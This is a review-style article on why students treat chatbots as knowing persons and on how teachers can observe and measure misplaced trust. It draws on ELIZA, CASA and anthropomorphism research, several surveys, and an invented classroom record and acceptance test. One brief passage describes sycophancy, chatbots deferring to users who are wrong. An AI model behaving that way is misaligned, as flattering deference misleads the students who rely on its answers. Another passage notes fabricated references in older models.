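# Students who treat chatbots as knowing persons: causes, signs and consequences for learning

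## What it means to treat a chatbot as a knowing person

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Students ask them to explain a proof, look over an essay or check a date, much as they would ask a teacher. Many students also thank the chatbot, ask what it thinks and trust its answers. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. Trusting a chatbot's answers is different from anthropomorphism, though the two often occur together.

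Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed Chinese middle-school pupils for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*. One pupil described picking B on a question, getting D from the chatbot, and said, "I'll definitely believe it." The pupil may see the chatbot as a partner with something like a mind. The pupil also credits it with knowing better, at least on this question, and is ready to give up B for D.

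Researchers distinguish mind attribution, trust and reliance. Mind attribution is a person's belief about which mental capacities a chatbot has, and researchers usually divide those capacities into intelligence (knowing, reasoning, planning) and experience (feeling, being conscious). Trust is a student's belief or feeling that the chatbot's answers are dependable. Qiu and colleagues quote an older definition of trust in machines as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A student is vulnerable because a wrong answer could lose them marks or leave them with a lasting misconception. Reliance is what the student does with the answer, whether they accept it, change their own answer to match it, check it or reject it. Reliance doesn't always follow trust, since a student can check a chatbot they trust out of habit, or copy an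 answer they distrust because a deadline is close.

Students' impression of a chatbot as human-like also doesn't always match their trust in it. Another pupil in the same interviews found the phrase "tries its best" too anthropomorphic. The teenagers interviewed treated chatbots mainly as tools for finding information and polishing writing, yet they generally reported fairly high trust. Kim, Kosakovsky Pond and MacNeil (2025), in *Conversations over Clicks*, describe nearly the reverse. Kim, a doctoral student who already knew a lot about AI, spent two weeks and 92 queries learning an unfamiliar topic in bioinformatics with a chatbot, and kept a journal. Kim wrote of a "cheerful" and "amiable" chatbot with "mediocre" and "superficial" content, and checked its claims constantly. Even so, Kim sometimes gave the chatbot what the paper calls misplaced "anthropomorphic credibility", and carried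 an error forward. This is one person's self-observation with an older open model, so it shows that a careful user can make this mistake, but not how often it happens.

### Fluent answers and true answers

A language model writes an answer one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from the question and the text so far, adds a likely one and repeats. Developers train the model further on answers that people have rated and on problems with checkable solutions, and many chatbots now search the web or work through intermediate steps before they reply. These methods make true answers more likely, but they don't make false answers sound different. A chatbot can correctly name the capital of Australia and give the wrong year for a minor treaty, with the same grammar and confident manner. In people, fluency is some evidence of knowledge,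 because someone who has never heard of the treaty will usually hesitate, hedge or change the subject.

Invented references were once the clearest example. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) cite tests in which 11% to 43% of the references GPT-4 supplied did not exist, although the testers had asked for real ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the leading chatbots of late 2026 answer most school and university questions correctly, so a student who believes them will usually be right.

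Trust is therefore often reasonable, and Reinecke and colleagues point to cases in which students would have done better academically had they trusted the chatbot more. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026), a review of research on automation and teaching, likewise describes two opposite failures: accepting a machine's output uncritically, and rejecting it excessively after seeing the machine make a mistake.

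The concern is misplaced trust, which does not depend on accuracy, so a student accepts wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 homework questions right. One student accepts all 100 answers. Another accepts 93 of the 95 right answers and one of the five wrong ones. Both might tick "I trust it" on a questionnaire, even though the first accepted every error and the second accepted only 20% of them. This difference is harder to see when a chatbot is accurate, because it gives so few wrong answers.

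This definition leaves aside whether a chatbot "knows" anything, which philosophers and AI researchers dispute. Some hold that knowledge requires a grasp of meaning, or contact with the world, that a text-producing program lacks. Others reply that a system which answers reliably, explains its answers and applies them to new problems has done everything an examiner asks of a student. On the related question of understanding, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) argues that even two people never understand each other totally, so saying that a machine understands something must mean that it understands well enough for some purpose. Teachers can treat knowledge in the same practical way. They don't need to decide what goes on inside the program to count the wrong answers that students accept from it.

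### Why people respond to a program as to a person

In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that many now call the first chatbot. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he wanted a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, particularly how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and did not set out to build a chatbot.

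ELIZA worked by simple text manipulation (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scanned a sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using that keyword's template, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. It answered "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you", reusing the word "hate". When it found no keyword, it could print "Please go on". The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, and so supplies the "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability" that the reply lacks.

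Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The more famous case is Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was not a person. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program kept up its illusion, but she may have just wanted privacy from her employer, as she might have wanted it for a diary. On either reading, the story is about confiding in a machine rather than believing one, since ELIZA offered her no facts to believe.

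The observation suggests that students will read a vague explanation generously and supply the missing sense themselves. According to Weizenbaum (1966), people explain away odd replies for a while, and may even think more highly of their partner as a result, but after too many excuses they lose their image of the partner entirely. A postgraduate in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) similarly built up trust in the chatbot, then lost it for complex work after looking up references that did not exist. Students also met ELIZA's descendants early. *ELIZA the original chatbot applied like a modern LLM* (Shrager, 2024) traces an extended version that Edwin Taylor described in 1968 as a tutor. Weizenbaum wrote that the test of understanding, "as every teacher should know", is to draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not just to keep a conversation going. The comparison with current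 chatbots is limited because ELIZA failed that test completely, while chatbots in 2026 pass it much of the time.

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) gave a more general explanation. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, so people respond socially to media automatically and without noticing. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a rare and mistaken belief. People are polite to a computer even when they know it has no feelings.

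On this account, all students would respond socially to a chatbot, whatever their age or technical training. They would do so most when tired or distracted, because treating the machine as a mere tool takes effort. Asking students about it would reveal little, since they would sincerely deny it. Typing "thank you" would also not be evidence that a student believes the chatbot is a person.

The politeness experiment did not replicate in a larger study. In the original, a computer tutor presented facts, set a test and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on the same machine gave it 5.6 on the study's index, while those who rated it on an identical machine next door gave it 4.5, but each group had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found a score of 5.7 in both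 groups. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the usual name for the theory.) Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new. If so, students who grow up with chatbots should do this less and less. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a related revision of the theory, in which people who use machines for a long time develop separate habits for dealing with them, and these replace the habits they learned with humans.

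It is unclear how far the failed replication applies to chatbots. The tutor never called itself "I" or used language that suggested a self or emotions, whereas chatbots routinely do both. Qadir and Mumtaz think conversational AI revives and strengthens the old effect, but this is their reading of the literature and they did not test it in an experiment. Heyselaar also notes that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared a network.

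Some people see a mind in a machine and others do not, a difference that ELIZA and the work of Reeves and Nass leave largely unexplained. In 2007 the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain it. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit. Human experience is the only lens people have, Nicholas Epley says in Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?*, and a feature such as a voice can be enough to make people use it. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the three, calls effectance motivation. The third is a lack of social connection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, Weizenbaum himself came to a similar view, that people starved of company put their judgment aside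 in order to believe that a program could care about them.

This theory is more useful to a teacher because it implies that some students will anthropomorphise chatbots more than others. A pupil with no idea how a language model works has to interpret it mostly through what they know about people, and should anthropomorphise it more than one who has studied the subject. Students who are lonely, or who are baffled by the chatbot's behaviour and need to predict it, should also anthropomorphise more. The same student might also see the chatbot as a person during a hard week and as a tool a month later.

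Reinecke and colleagues add an evolutionary explanation, overactive agency detection. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass and wrongly assumes it is a lion suffers a moment's fright, but wrongly assuming it is the wind may be fatal. If the second mistake is a hundred times worse, it is better to assume a lion even when the chance of one is about 1 in 100. Minds that evolved under these conditions will detect agents where there are none, and conversation is an especially strong sign of an agent. In one study they cite, infants of about a year watched an adult talk with a furry box that beeped back in turn. When the box swivelled, the infants followed its "gaze" as they would a person's.

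Expectations also affect whether people detect agents. In an empty virtual forest, people "detected" more beings when experimenters had told them the chance of meeting one was 95% rather than 5%, and this mattered more than whether mist obscured the view. If this account holds for students, nearly all of them will feel some pull towards seeing a chatbot as an agent, and a teacher who introduces it as a tutor who understands them will strengthen that pull. Reinecke and colleagues expect students who feel the pull more strongly to trust the chatbot's answers more often, whether right or wrong, even if it also helps some of them to learn. This expectation goes a step beyond the theory, because people can see something as an agent without trusting what it tells them.

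### Why a teacher's word deserves trust

Why a student believes a chatbot is a separate question from why the student senses an agent in it. Most of what people know comes from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Pupils cannot measure the distance to the sun or witness the French Revolution, and they would learn very little if they refused to rely on testimony. People avoid being gullible through epistemic vigilance, the ordinary checks they make on what others tell them. They consider whether the speaker knows the subject, has any reason to mislead them, and is saying something that fits with what they already know.

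Teachers normally pass these checks. Others have assessed their qualifications, and colleagues and parents will notice if they keep getting things wrong. They have little to gain from deceiving a class. A good teacher also says "I'm not sure, let me look it up", so pupils can see where the teacher's reliable knowledge ends. Pupils can therefore reasonably relax their vigilance, and they do so in response to signs that usually accompany competence and goodwill, such as a confident explanation or attention to a pupil's particular difficulty.

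A chatbot can produce those signs in every answer. It can use a conversational tone as easily in wrong answers as in right ones. This style resembles talk between people, with direct address, acknowledgement and tailored replies. Conversational tone is a trust cue, a feature of an answer that raises or lowers trust without itself showing whether the answer is true. An unchecked citation is also a trust cue. A chatbot's answers can still be worth believing, because a long record of correct answers is good evidence about any source, human or not. However, that record is evidence about the chatbot in general and doesn't settle whether the particular answer a student is judging is correct.

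The remaining check is to compare a reply with what one already knows, which is hard for students who have just started a topic because they know very little about it. Kim and colleagues report that bullet points and related terms, which normally help readers spot valuable information, were less useful in the chatbot's replies. Kim judged the replies mostly by prior knowledge of the field.

### From a human-like impression to poorer learning

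These ideas suggest a causal chain. If a chatbot seems human, students could trust it more and therefore check its answers less, which could lead them to accept its errors and learn less well. Any of these steps might not lead to the next.

Some evidence from outside education suggests that the impression of a person leads to trust. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants reported more trust in automation after using a chatbot than before. The paper partly attributes the rise to the chatbot's human-like qualities and warns that such qualities also foster misplaced trust. But it also names competence as a cause, and comparing questionnaires from before and after use cannot show whether trust rose because the chatbot seemed human or because it was useful. The comparison also does not show whether anyone would have accepted a wrong answer.

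*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) offers a plausible account of how trust affects whether students check a chatbot's answers. Students with low trust may verify answers or keep the chatbot for low-stakes tasks, while those with higher trust use its answers in their work more readily. This is the paper's interpretation, supported by earlier studies. The paper measured students' intention to use chatbots, not whether they checked answers, and trust affected that intention only indirectly, through how useful and easy to use students found the chatbots.

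Students may also stop checking a chatbot's answers for reasons unrelated to trust. Verification means checking an answer against something other than the chatbot, so asking it "are you sure?" does not count. Proper verification is slow. The replies that Kim and colleagues analysed averaged about 208 words, compared with 32 for the queries, and checking them wore Kim out, though Kim still distrusted them. A student this tired may miss an error even when the chatbot seems neither friendly nor wise.

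Whether an accepted error harms learning depends on what the error is and what happens next. A wrong date may be corrected in the next lesson, while a wrong idea of what a derivative is can harm a whole term's work. Learning can also suffer when every answer is right. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a study in which students did better at practice with an AI system but worse in the exam, where they had to work without it.

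## Signs that a student sees a person, and who shows them

A teacher can only infer what a student believes about a chatbot from how the student talks about it, what the student types to it and what the student does with its answers. Any of these can suggest that the student sees something like a person, but they also have ordinary explanations, since people talk about cars, printers and the weather as if they were people.

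### What students say and type

The names students give a chatbot are the easiest sign to notice. A student in a 2023 study, which Glessmer quotes in a blog post about trust between students and teachers, wrote, "It feels like having a smart friend which we ask anything". The student may feel some kind of relationship, but "feels like" marks a comparison, and "friend" may only mean that the chatbot is easy to approach. It helps to ask what the friend is good at, because "It knows everything" credits the chatbot with intelligence, while "it cares how I'm doing" also credits it with experience.

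The pronouns "he" and "she" are weaker evidence that a student sees a person than an English speaker might assume. _Werkzeug, Assistenz oder Partner*in?_ ("Tool, assistant or partner?"; Glawatzki and Jung, 2026) quotes a German student who calls ChatGPT "der", roughly "he". *Chatbot* is a masculine noun in German, so the student may be following the grammar. *From Support to Dependency* (Melchior and Farinosi, 2026) quotes an Italian student's complaint that when a user asks ChatGPT "are you sure?", "he changes his mind several times". Italian usually leaves the pronoun out, so this "he" may come from the translation.

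A student who says that a chatbot changed its mind, lied or couldn't be bothered is explaining an unreliable answer by something mental, which makes the remark more interesting than a pronoun such as "he" or "she". *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on how users react to nonsensical replies. Users with a computing background or long practice treated such a reply as an error and carried on, whereas novices thought the chatbot had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny. A student who attributes a motive to a chatbot may therefore have no other way to explain the mistake.

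The student may also have borrowed these words from others, such as journalists. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes a 2023 newspaper article that said of ChatGPT, "It can lie", and argues that such programs malfunction rather than lie. A student who says "it just wants to please me" is closer to the technical truth, because chatbots tend to defer to users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. That student may be more alert than a classmate who has never noticed it.

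Students also appeal to what a chatbot "thinks". "ChatGPT thinks it's B" may mean no more than "the textbook says B", so a teacher can learn more from whether the student adds a reason. A student who adds one and can defend it has got an argument from the chatbot, while a student who gives no reason is treating the chatbot's word as sufficient. That shows trust, but people trust a calculator in the same way without seeing it as a person. Asking the chatbot "what would you choose?" is a stronger sign that the student sees a mind with preferences, though the student may only want a definite answer.

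Chat logs show how students behave when no researcher is questioning them. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates. Some students argued with the chatbot as they might with a person ("You're wrong, fix it immediately"), but only about 1% of the interactions involved role-play or fictional dialogue. The strongest predictor of heavier use in a given week was how many times ChatGPT had apologised to the student the week before. Ammari and colleagues think that students find it rewarding when the chatbot admits a fault and repairs it, much as they would with a person. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT apologises mostly to students who catch its mistakes, and that these students are often working on an assignment that continues into the next week.

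Using a chatbot as a partner is a similarly ambiguous sign. A student who asks one to play the opponent in a debate may see it entirely as a tool. Sharing worries with it, or feeling obliged to consult it, is stronger evidence that the student sees a person.

Politeness is the least informative sign. *Generative AI in Training and Coaching* (2025) describes an exploratory study in which five people worded a request for an image. One participant called the AI a "thing" and expected it only to carry out well-defined functions, but still wrote "please". The participants who saw the AI as more human-like tended to give it looser instructions and more creative freedom. How much a student lets the chatbot decide may therefore be a better sign than politeness, although a study of five people can only suggest this.

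### A tool in the interview, a partner in practice

Glawatzki and Jung interviewed 16 students at the University of Münster, eight of computer science and eight of communication, for about an hour each. The students first described how they used ChatGPT, then spent 15 to 20 minutes thinking aloud while doing tasks with ChatGPT-3.5. The tasks were to write a poem about summer, decide a trolley dilemma (a moral puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several) and, if time remained, draft an email giving notice. Afterwards the interviewers asked what the students had expected and felt, and what role, if any, they would give ChatGPT.

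When they reflected on ChatGPT, most students described it as a tool or an assistant. One called it a "stronger search engine" and another called it an underpaid intern. Kristin (the names are pseudonyms) said she would never let it decide anything. During the trolley task, however, several students asked it for advice on their decision or asked which choice it would make. Kim, who said she had already made up her mind, called the reply a second opinion and then added "in quotation marks", as if to take the phrase back.

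Glawatzki and Jung conclude that students anthropomorphised ChatGPT unconsciously while using it and denied this on reflection. This fits Reeves and Nass's expectation that people respond socially to machines and sincerely deny it. But the students had to work on a moral dilemma with ChatGPT, so asking which option it would pick was an obvious thing to try and is weak evidence of an unconscious belief. Some students also knew they were treating it like a person. Kai talked to ChatGPT "normally", as he would to a person, because it felt more natural.

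Kilian's interview is the most useful for a teacher. He said he took care not to start feeling too strongly about ChatGPT, and sometimes had to remind himself that it was a tool he was free not to use, not a sparring partner he had to consult. He also said he didn't check its information because it was usually correct. Although he guarded against seeing ChatGPT as a person, he was still open to believing its wrong answers, and a teacher who listened only for descriptions of it as human-like would have missed this. Immanuel was nearly the opposite. He felt "on the same wavelength" as ChatGPT and occasionally used it in place of an emotional conversation, yet he would have expected more from a professor.

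The study provides less evidence on whether students see a person who *knows* things because, as Glawatzki and Jung point out, none of the tasks required ChatGPT to teach the students anything. All 16 students were studying subjects that deal with AI, which may have encouraged them to talk about tools, and they used a text-only model that is long out of date.

Students can also openly view AI as both a tool and a partner. *Aesthetic Experience and Educational Value in Co-creating Art with Generative AI* (2025) reports a survey of 112 learners, most of them university students. Of these, 77 agreed with the statement "I am the director; AI merely executes instructions", and 46 agreed that they and the AI were equal partners. The two figures add up to 123, so at least 11 people agreed with both. A teacher who asks such students to choose between "tool" and "partner" will miss one of their views.

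### Human-like and system-like trust

Students' reasons for trusting a chatbot show the same mixture. For *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) surveyed 229 undergraduates at the University of Florida in autumn 2024. The students watched a short video about ChatGPT and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Some statements measured human-like trust, the kind people normally place in other people when they believe them to be able, well-meaning and honest. Two examples are that a chatbot "would act in my best interest" and "would be truthful in a conversation with me". Others measured system-like trust, the belief that a technology has the right functions, gives useful help and works consistently. An example is that a chatbot "would not fail to assist me". Pitts and Motamedi expected human-like trust to predict all four outcomes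 they measured better than system-like trust, because chatbots converse.

| What the students reported | Human-like trust | System-like trust |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to depend on a chatbot while learning | 0.539 | 0.378 |
| Intention to use one | 0.056 | 0.714 |
| Finding it useful | 0.266 | 0.618 |
| Enjoying it | 0.359 | 0.397 |

Each number is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when that kind of trust rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The expectation held only for willingness to depend on a chatbot. Intention to use one was associated almost entirely with system-like trust, and the 0.056 for human-like trust was too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps students start using a chatbot because it works, then come to depend on it because it seems honest and well-meaning. If so, dependence should concern teachers more than use,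 since a student who depends on a chatbot is more exposed to its errors.

The statistics are too uncertain to settle this. Students' scores for the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.823, so they shared about two thirds of their variation. When two predictors are so strongly correlated, it is hard to say how much of an outcome to attribute to each. Pitts and Motamedi acknowledge the overlap and suggest that trust in AI may be a distinct mixture of the two.

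A high score for human-like trust is not by itself a sign of anthropomorphism, because of how the statements are worded. One item describes a chatbot as "a capable and proficient tool". A student can agree with that, and can expect a chatbot to be "truthful", without imagining a person. The students were lukewarm about the most personal statements. They gave an average of 2.83 to the idea that a chatbot would be sincere, compared with 4.00 for the idea that chatbots have the functions needed to help them learn. The outcomes were also self-reported, and nobody tested whether the students would accept an answer they were given.

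When researchers don't mention human-like traits, students talk mostly about usefulness. Between October 2023 and March 2024, Melchior and Farinosi asked 1,347 students at 24 Italian universities two open questions about the main advantages and disadvantages of ChatGPT and similar systems. They sorted the answers by theme, and one answer could count under several. Saving time and effort appeared in about half of the answers (695 of 1,344) and made up 41.6% of all the advantages they coded. Quick access to information made up another 14.3%.

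Students only occasionally described chatbots in human terms. One valued "an entity that explains and re-explains without ever getting bored", and another liked having "someone" to bring a dilemma to. The survey helps balance the Münster interviews because it suggests that few students think first of companionship or conversation when they judge a chatbot. It cannot show that few of them see a person, since many students would also name saving time as an advantage of a human tutor. It also used a convenience sample, nearly half of which came from engineering and computing.

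### How common personal use is

Official surveys measure how young people use chatbots, which is easier than measuring whether they see a chatbot as a person. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for *Talking to machines*, a report that Australia's eSafety Commissioner published in August. They distinguished AI assistants marketed for practical tasks, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, from AI companions marketed for friendship or emotional support. They found that 78% of the children had used an assistant and 8% had used a companion.

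Half of those who had used an assistant had done so for at least one personal or social reason, which works out at about 39% of all the children. This category is broad, however. It includes asking for advice about physical health, and a child who types in a symptom may regard ChatGPT as a search engine. Some of the narrower figures, which cover users of assistants and companions together, are closer to what people do with one another:

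- 22% had chatted about their feelings or challenges.
- 17% had simply chatted, for example about their interests.
- 12% had shared secrets.

Even these children, like Weizenbaum's secretary, may not have believed that anyone was listening. The figures may also be too low, because the researchers recruited children through their parents from an online panel, and children recruited this way may prefer not to mention secrets. The panel was not a random sample, so the percentages are estimates for Australian children and a poor guide to other countries.

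University students can be counted as using a chatbot as a "partner" without thinking of it as one. Hoffmann's *Inspiration und Information* analysed 3,997 questionnaires from a German survey of autumn 2023 on chatbots in academic writing and found that the partner role was the most common. But Hoffmann assigned the roles based on the uses that students reported, and a student who asked for ideas and information could be placed in the partner group. WGU Labs' *Trust, Technology, and the Human Touch*, which covers 545 students at Western Governors University in September 2025, found that they remained firmly attached to human contact for complex academic problems, so they still seem to distinguish a chatbot from a teacher when the work gets hard.

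### Which students are more prone

Most of the evidence on individual differences comes from questionnaires that students filled in once. Such studies can show that two traits are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

Social anxiety is one such trait. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* reports on 501 valid questionnaires from students in southwest China. More anxious students rated chatbots more intelligent, and this rating accounted statistically for the link between anxiety and trust. Students who credited AI with personality and empathy also rated it more intelligent, but seeing AI as human-like did not significantly change the strength of the link between perceived intelligence and trust.

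If these links are causal, anxious students trust a chatbot mainly because it seems competent, and a teacher who listens for warm or affectionate language could overlook them. But trusting chatbots may also lead students to rate them as cleverer, and practising conversation mostly with software may make students more anxious around people.

In *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, Lan, Liu and Chen (2026) found a related pattern among 538 Chinese students. Those who saw conversational AI as more human-like and more responsive also reported more attachment to it and more trust in it, and both were associated with greater use for learning. Lan and colleagues write that attachment and trust "promoted" this use, but their single questionnaire cannot establish that, since students could equally become attached to something they already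 use every day.

There is less evidence on loneliness, although the theory of Epley and his colleagues predicts that lonely people will anthropomorphise more. Immanuel said that a person is still better to talk to about complicated matters, but that ChatGPT is quite good when nobody is available. Glawatzki and Jung connect this with earlier findings that lonely and isolated people are more likely to use AI as an emotional partner. In the Australian survey, children with a disability and sexually diverse teenagers were more likely than others to talk to AI about their feelings. They may have fewer people they can safely ask, but we can't tell from percentages of use whether that is the reason.

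The research on nonsensical replies suggests that experience with chatbots makes students less likely to see them as persons, but the Münster interviews complicate this. Several computer science students treated ChatGPT as an equal partner who thinks along with them, while only one communication student clearly did, although the computer scientists presumably knew more about the technology. With eight students in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

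It may also reflect what the students had learned to say. The communication students in particular avoided giving ChatGPT human traits because they considered doing so dangerous. A teacher can conclude little from the absence of such language in a class that has been taught to avoid it.

### A short interview and observation

The procedure below adapts Glawatzki and Jung's method for a session of about 25 minutes with one student. The main change is that the student has something to learn.

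1. **Talk about use (5 minutes).** Ask what the student did with a chatbot the last time they used one, and what they did with the answer. Refer to the chatbot by its product name, and avoid "he", "think", "know" and "lie", so that any such words come from the student.
2. **Watch a task (12 minutes).** Give the student a question on a topic they have just begun, with a chatbot open and a textbook within reach. Ask them to think aloud. Write down their exact words and actions, and save the chat.
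3. **Go back to particular moments (8 minutes).** Quote something the student typed or said and ask what they meant by it. If the chatbot made a mistake, ask what they think happened. Leave "is it more like a tool, an assistant, a partner or something else?" until the end, because it suggests answers, and let the student choose more than one.

The observer should record stated belief and observed behaviour in separate columns. Stated belief is what the student says a chatbot is, can do or deserves. Observed behaviour is what the student types to the chatbot and does with its answers. If there is no evidence for one column, the observer should leave it empty rather than infer it from the other.

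There are practical reasons to keep the columns separate. As in Münster, what students say may not match what they do, and some may give the answer they think a teacher wants. Their behaviour can also be misread, since a student may close a textbook because they are tired. Merging the columns would also spoil any later attempt to find a cause. If an observer counts unchecked answers as proof that a student sees the chatbot as a person, that belief will appear to explain the unchecked answers only because the observer defined it that way.

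A second person should code part of the notes independently. When coders on Ammari's team disagreed, they took it as a sign that a category was badly defined and rewrote the definition. A school could sensibly do the same.

The following record is invented. Dana, a first-year student, is working on pendulums.

| Moment | What Dana says or does | Stated belief | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
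| Opening talk | "It's a program. I use it like a calculator for words." | Tool | |
| Start of the task | Types "Hi, can you please explain what decides how long a pendulum takes to swing?" | | Polite wording, nothing inferred |
| The chatbot explains that length matters and weight does not | Says "Oh, I'd have said the heavy one was faster" and changes the answer on the worksheet | | Changes own answer without checking |
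| The chatbot misreads 4 metres as 9 in a photo and gives 6 seconds instead of 4 | Says "He's not paying attention", looks at the worksheet and types the right length | Mental explanation of an error, to follow up | Checks against the worksheet and corrects |
| End of the task | Types "Which formula would you learn for the exam?" and copies the reply, with the textbook shut | | Asks for a preference, accepts without checking |
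| Asked about "not paying attention" | "It misread the photo. That's just how I talk." | Mechanical explanation of the error | |
| Asked about the changed answer | "It made sense, and it's usually right." | Trusts its accuracy | |

Two entries hint that Dana sees the chatbot as a person, the remark about attention and the request for a preference, though Dana explained away the remark. There are clearer signs that Dana relies on the chatbot, because Dana changed one answer and copied a formula without opening the book. Telling Dana that a chatbot is not a person would probably change very little, since Dana already says so. Finding out whether Dana accepts wrong explanations as readily as right ones would be more useful. We can't tell from this session, because the chatbot's physics was correct and the only mistake was a misread number that Dana could see on the worksheet.

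## Measuring whether a student's trust is misplaced

To find out whether a student like Dana can tell good physics from bad, a teacher has to show the student both right and wrong answers and know which are which.

### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies, of which 24 used self-reports alone and only two used behaviour alone.

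A questionnaire of this kind gives each student one score, which can't show both how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. *Beyond checking*, a 2026 paper on AI in higher education, similarly argues that a trust scale can't replace observing a decision, and that nobody can judge that decision without a standard for the quality of the answer.

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much a questionnaire can miss. Fifty undergraduates solved 14 Python problems with a chatbot whose suggestions were right for eight problems and wrong for six. The general trust in AI that students reported before the task had no significant correlation with how many wrong suggestions they followed, though with only 50 students the study could have missed a weak link. Students who followed more wrong suggestions did tend to report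 more trust in this chatbot afterwards (r = 0.44), but that correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between students. The higher trust may also be a result of missing the errors, since a student who noticed none had reason to rate the chatbot highly.

Students may also rely on a chatbot they say they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who doubted AI's competence but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." A trust questionnaire would probably have classed these students as cautious, although their heavy use is also self-reported.

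Ratings of individual answers are more informative than a general questionnaire about trust. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers, giving right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so their ratings were only weakly related to whether an answer was right. A general questionnaire is still useful for following a class's attitude over a term. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, but adds that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment.

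### The acceptance test

Counting how often students agree with a chatbot isn't enough either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that an agreement rate doesn't show whether the advice was right. The test below separates agreement with right answers from agreement with wrong ones.

1. **Prepare two answers to each question.** Choose questions on a topic the class is studying, and write a right and a wrong chatbot answer to each, similar in length and tone. Pal and colleagues did this for electrical engineering, and built the errors around known misconceptions. It can be hard to get a wrong answer from a current chatbot. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, report that their model refused to state a falsehood and sometimes explained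 why, which gave the trick away. They inserted errors by code after the model had replied, and a teacher can do the same by hand.
2. **Mix the versions at random.** Some students should see the right answer to question 7 and others the wrong one. Otherwise the wrong answers may happen to belong to the harder questions.
3. **Ask for the student's own answer first.** Without it, a teacher can't distinguish a student who took the answer from the chatbot from one who already had it. Raees and Papangelis found this step in 20 of the 22 experiments.
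4. **Show the chatbot's answer and let the student check it.** Allow the textbook, notes and websites that students would have at home. Record what they open, including any cited source, and how long they take.
5. **Record the final answer and a confidence rating.** The student has accepted the chatbot's answer if the final answer matches it.
6. **Correct the errors afterwards.** Students should not leave with a misconception that the test gave them.

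The third step has a drawback, because people may stick to an answer once they have written it down. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. People adopted correct AI advice only 34% of the time when it contradicted their first answer. To learn what happens in ordinary homework, a teacher could have students skip the first answer on half the questions and see whether they accept the chatbot's answers more or less often.

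Confidence and checking should be recorded separately, since neither is a reliable sign of good judgment. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people were more confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (5.10 against 4.82). When it was wrong, they also asked follow-up questions less often (29% against 34%) and spent less time on each question (63 seconds against 71). The paper suggests that people's own intuitions about these questions may have been mistaken, which would mean the chatbot's errors matched what they already thought.

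### Two students and twenty answers

The two students in this example are invented. Each sees 20 chatbot answers, of which 16 are right and 4 are wrong.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 15 of 16 (94%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| Bias (c) | −1.10 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

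A's trust seems misplaced from the acceptance rates alone. A accepts wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, while B accepts right answers three times as readily as wrong ones.

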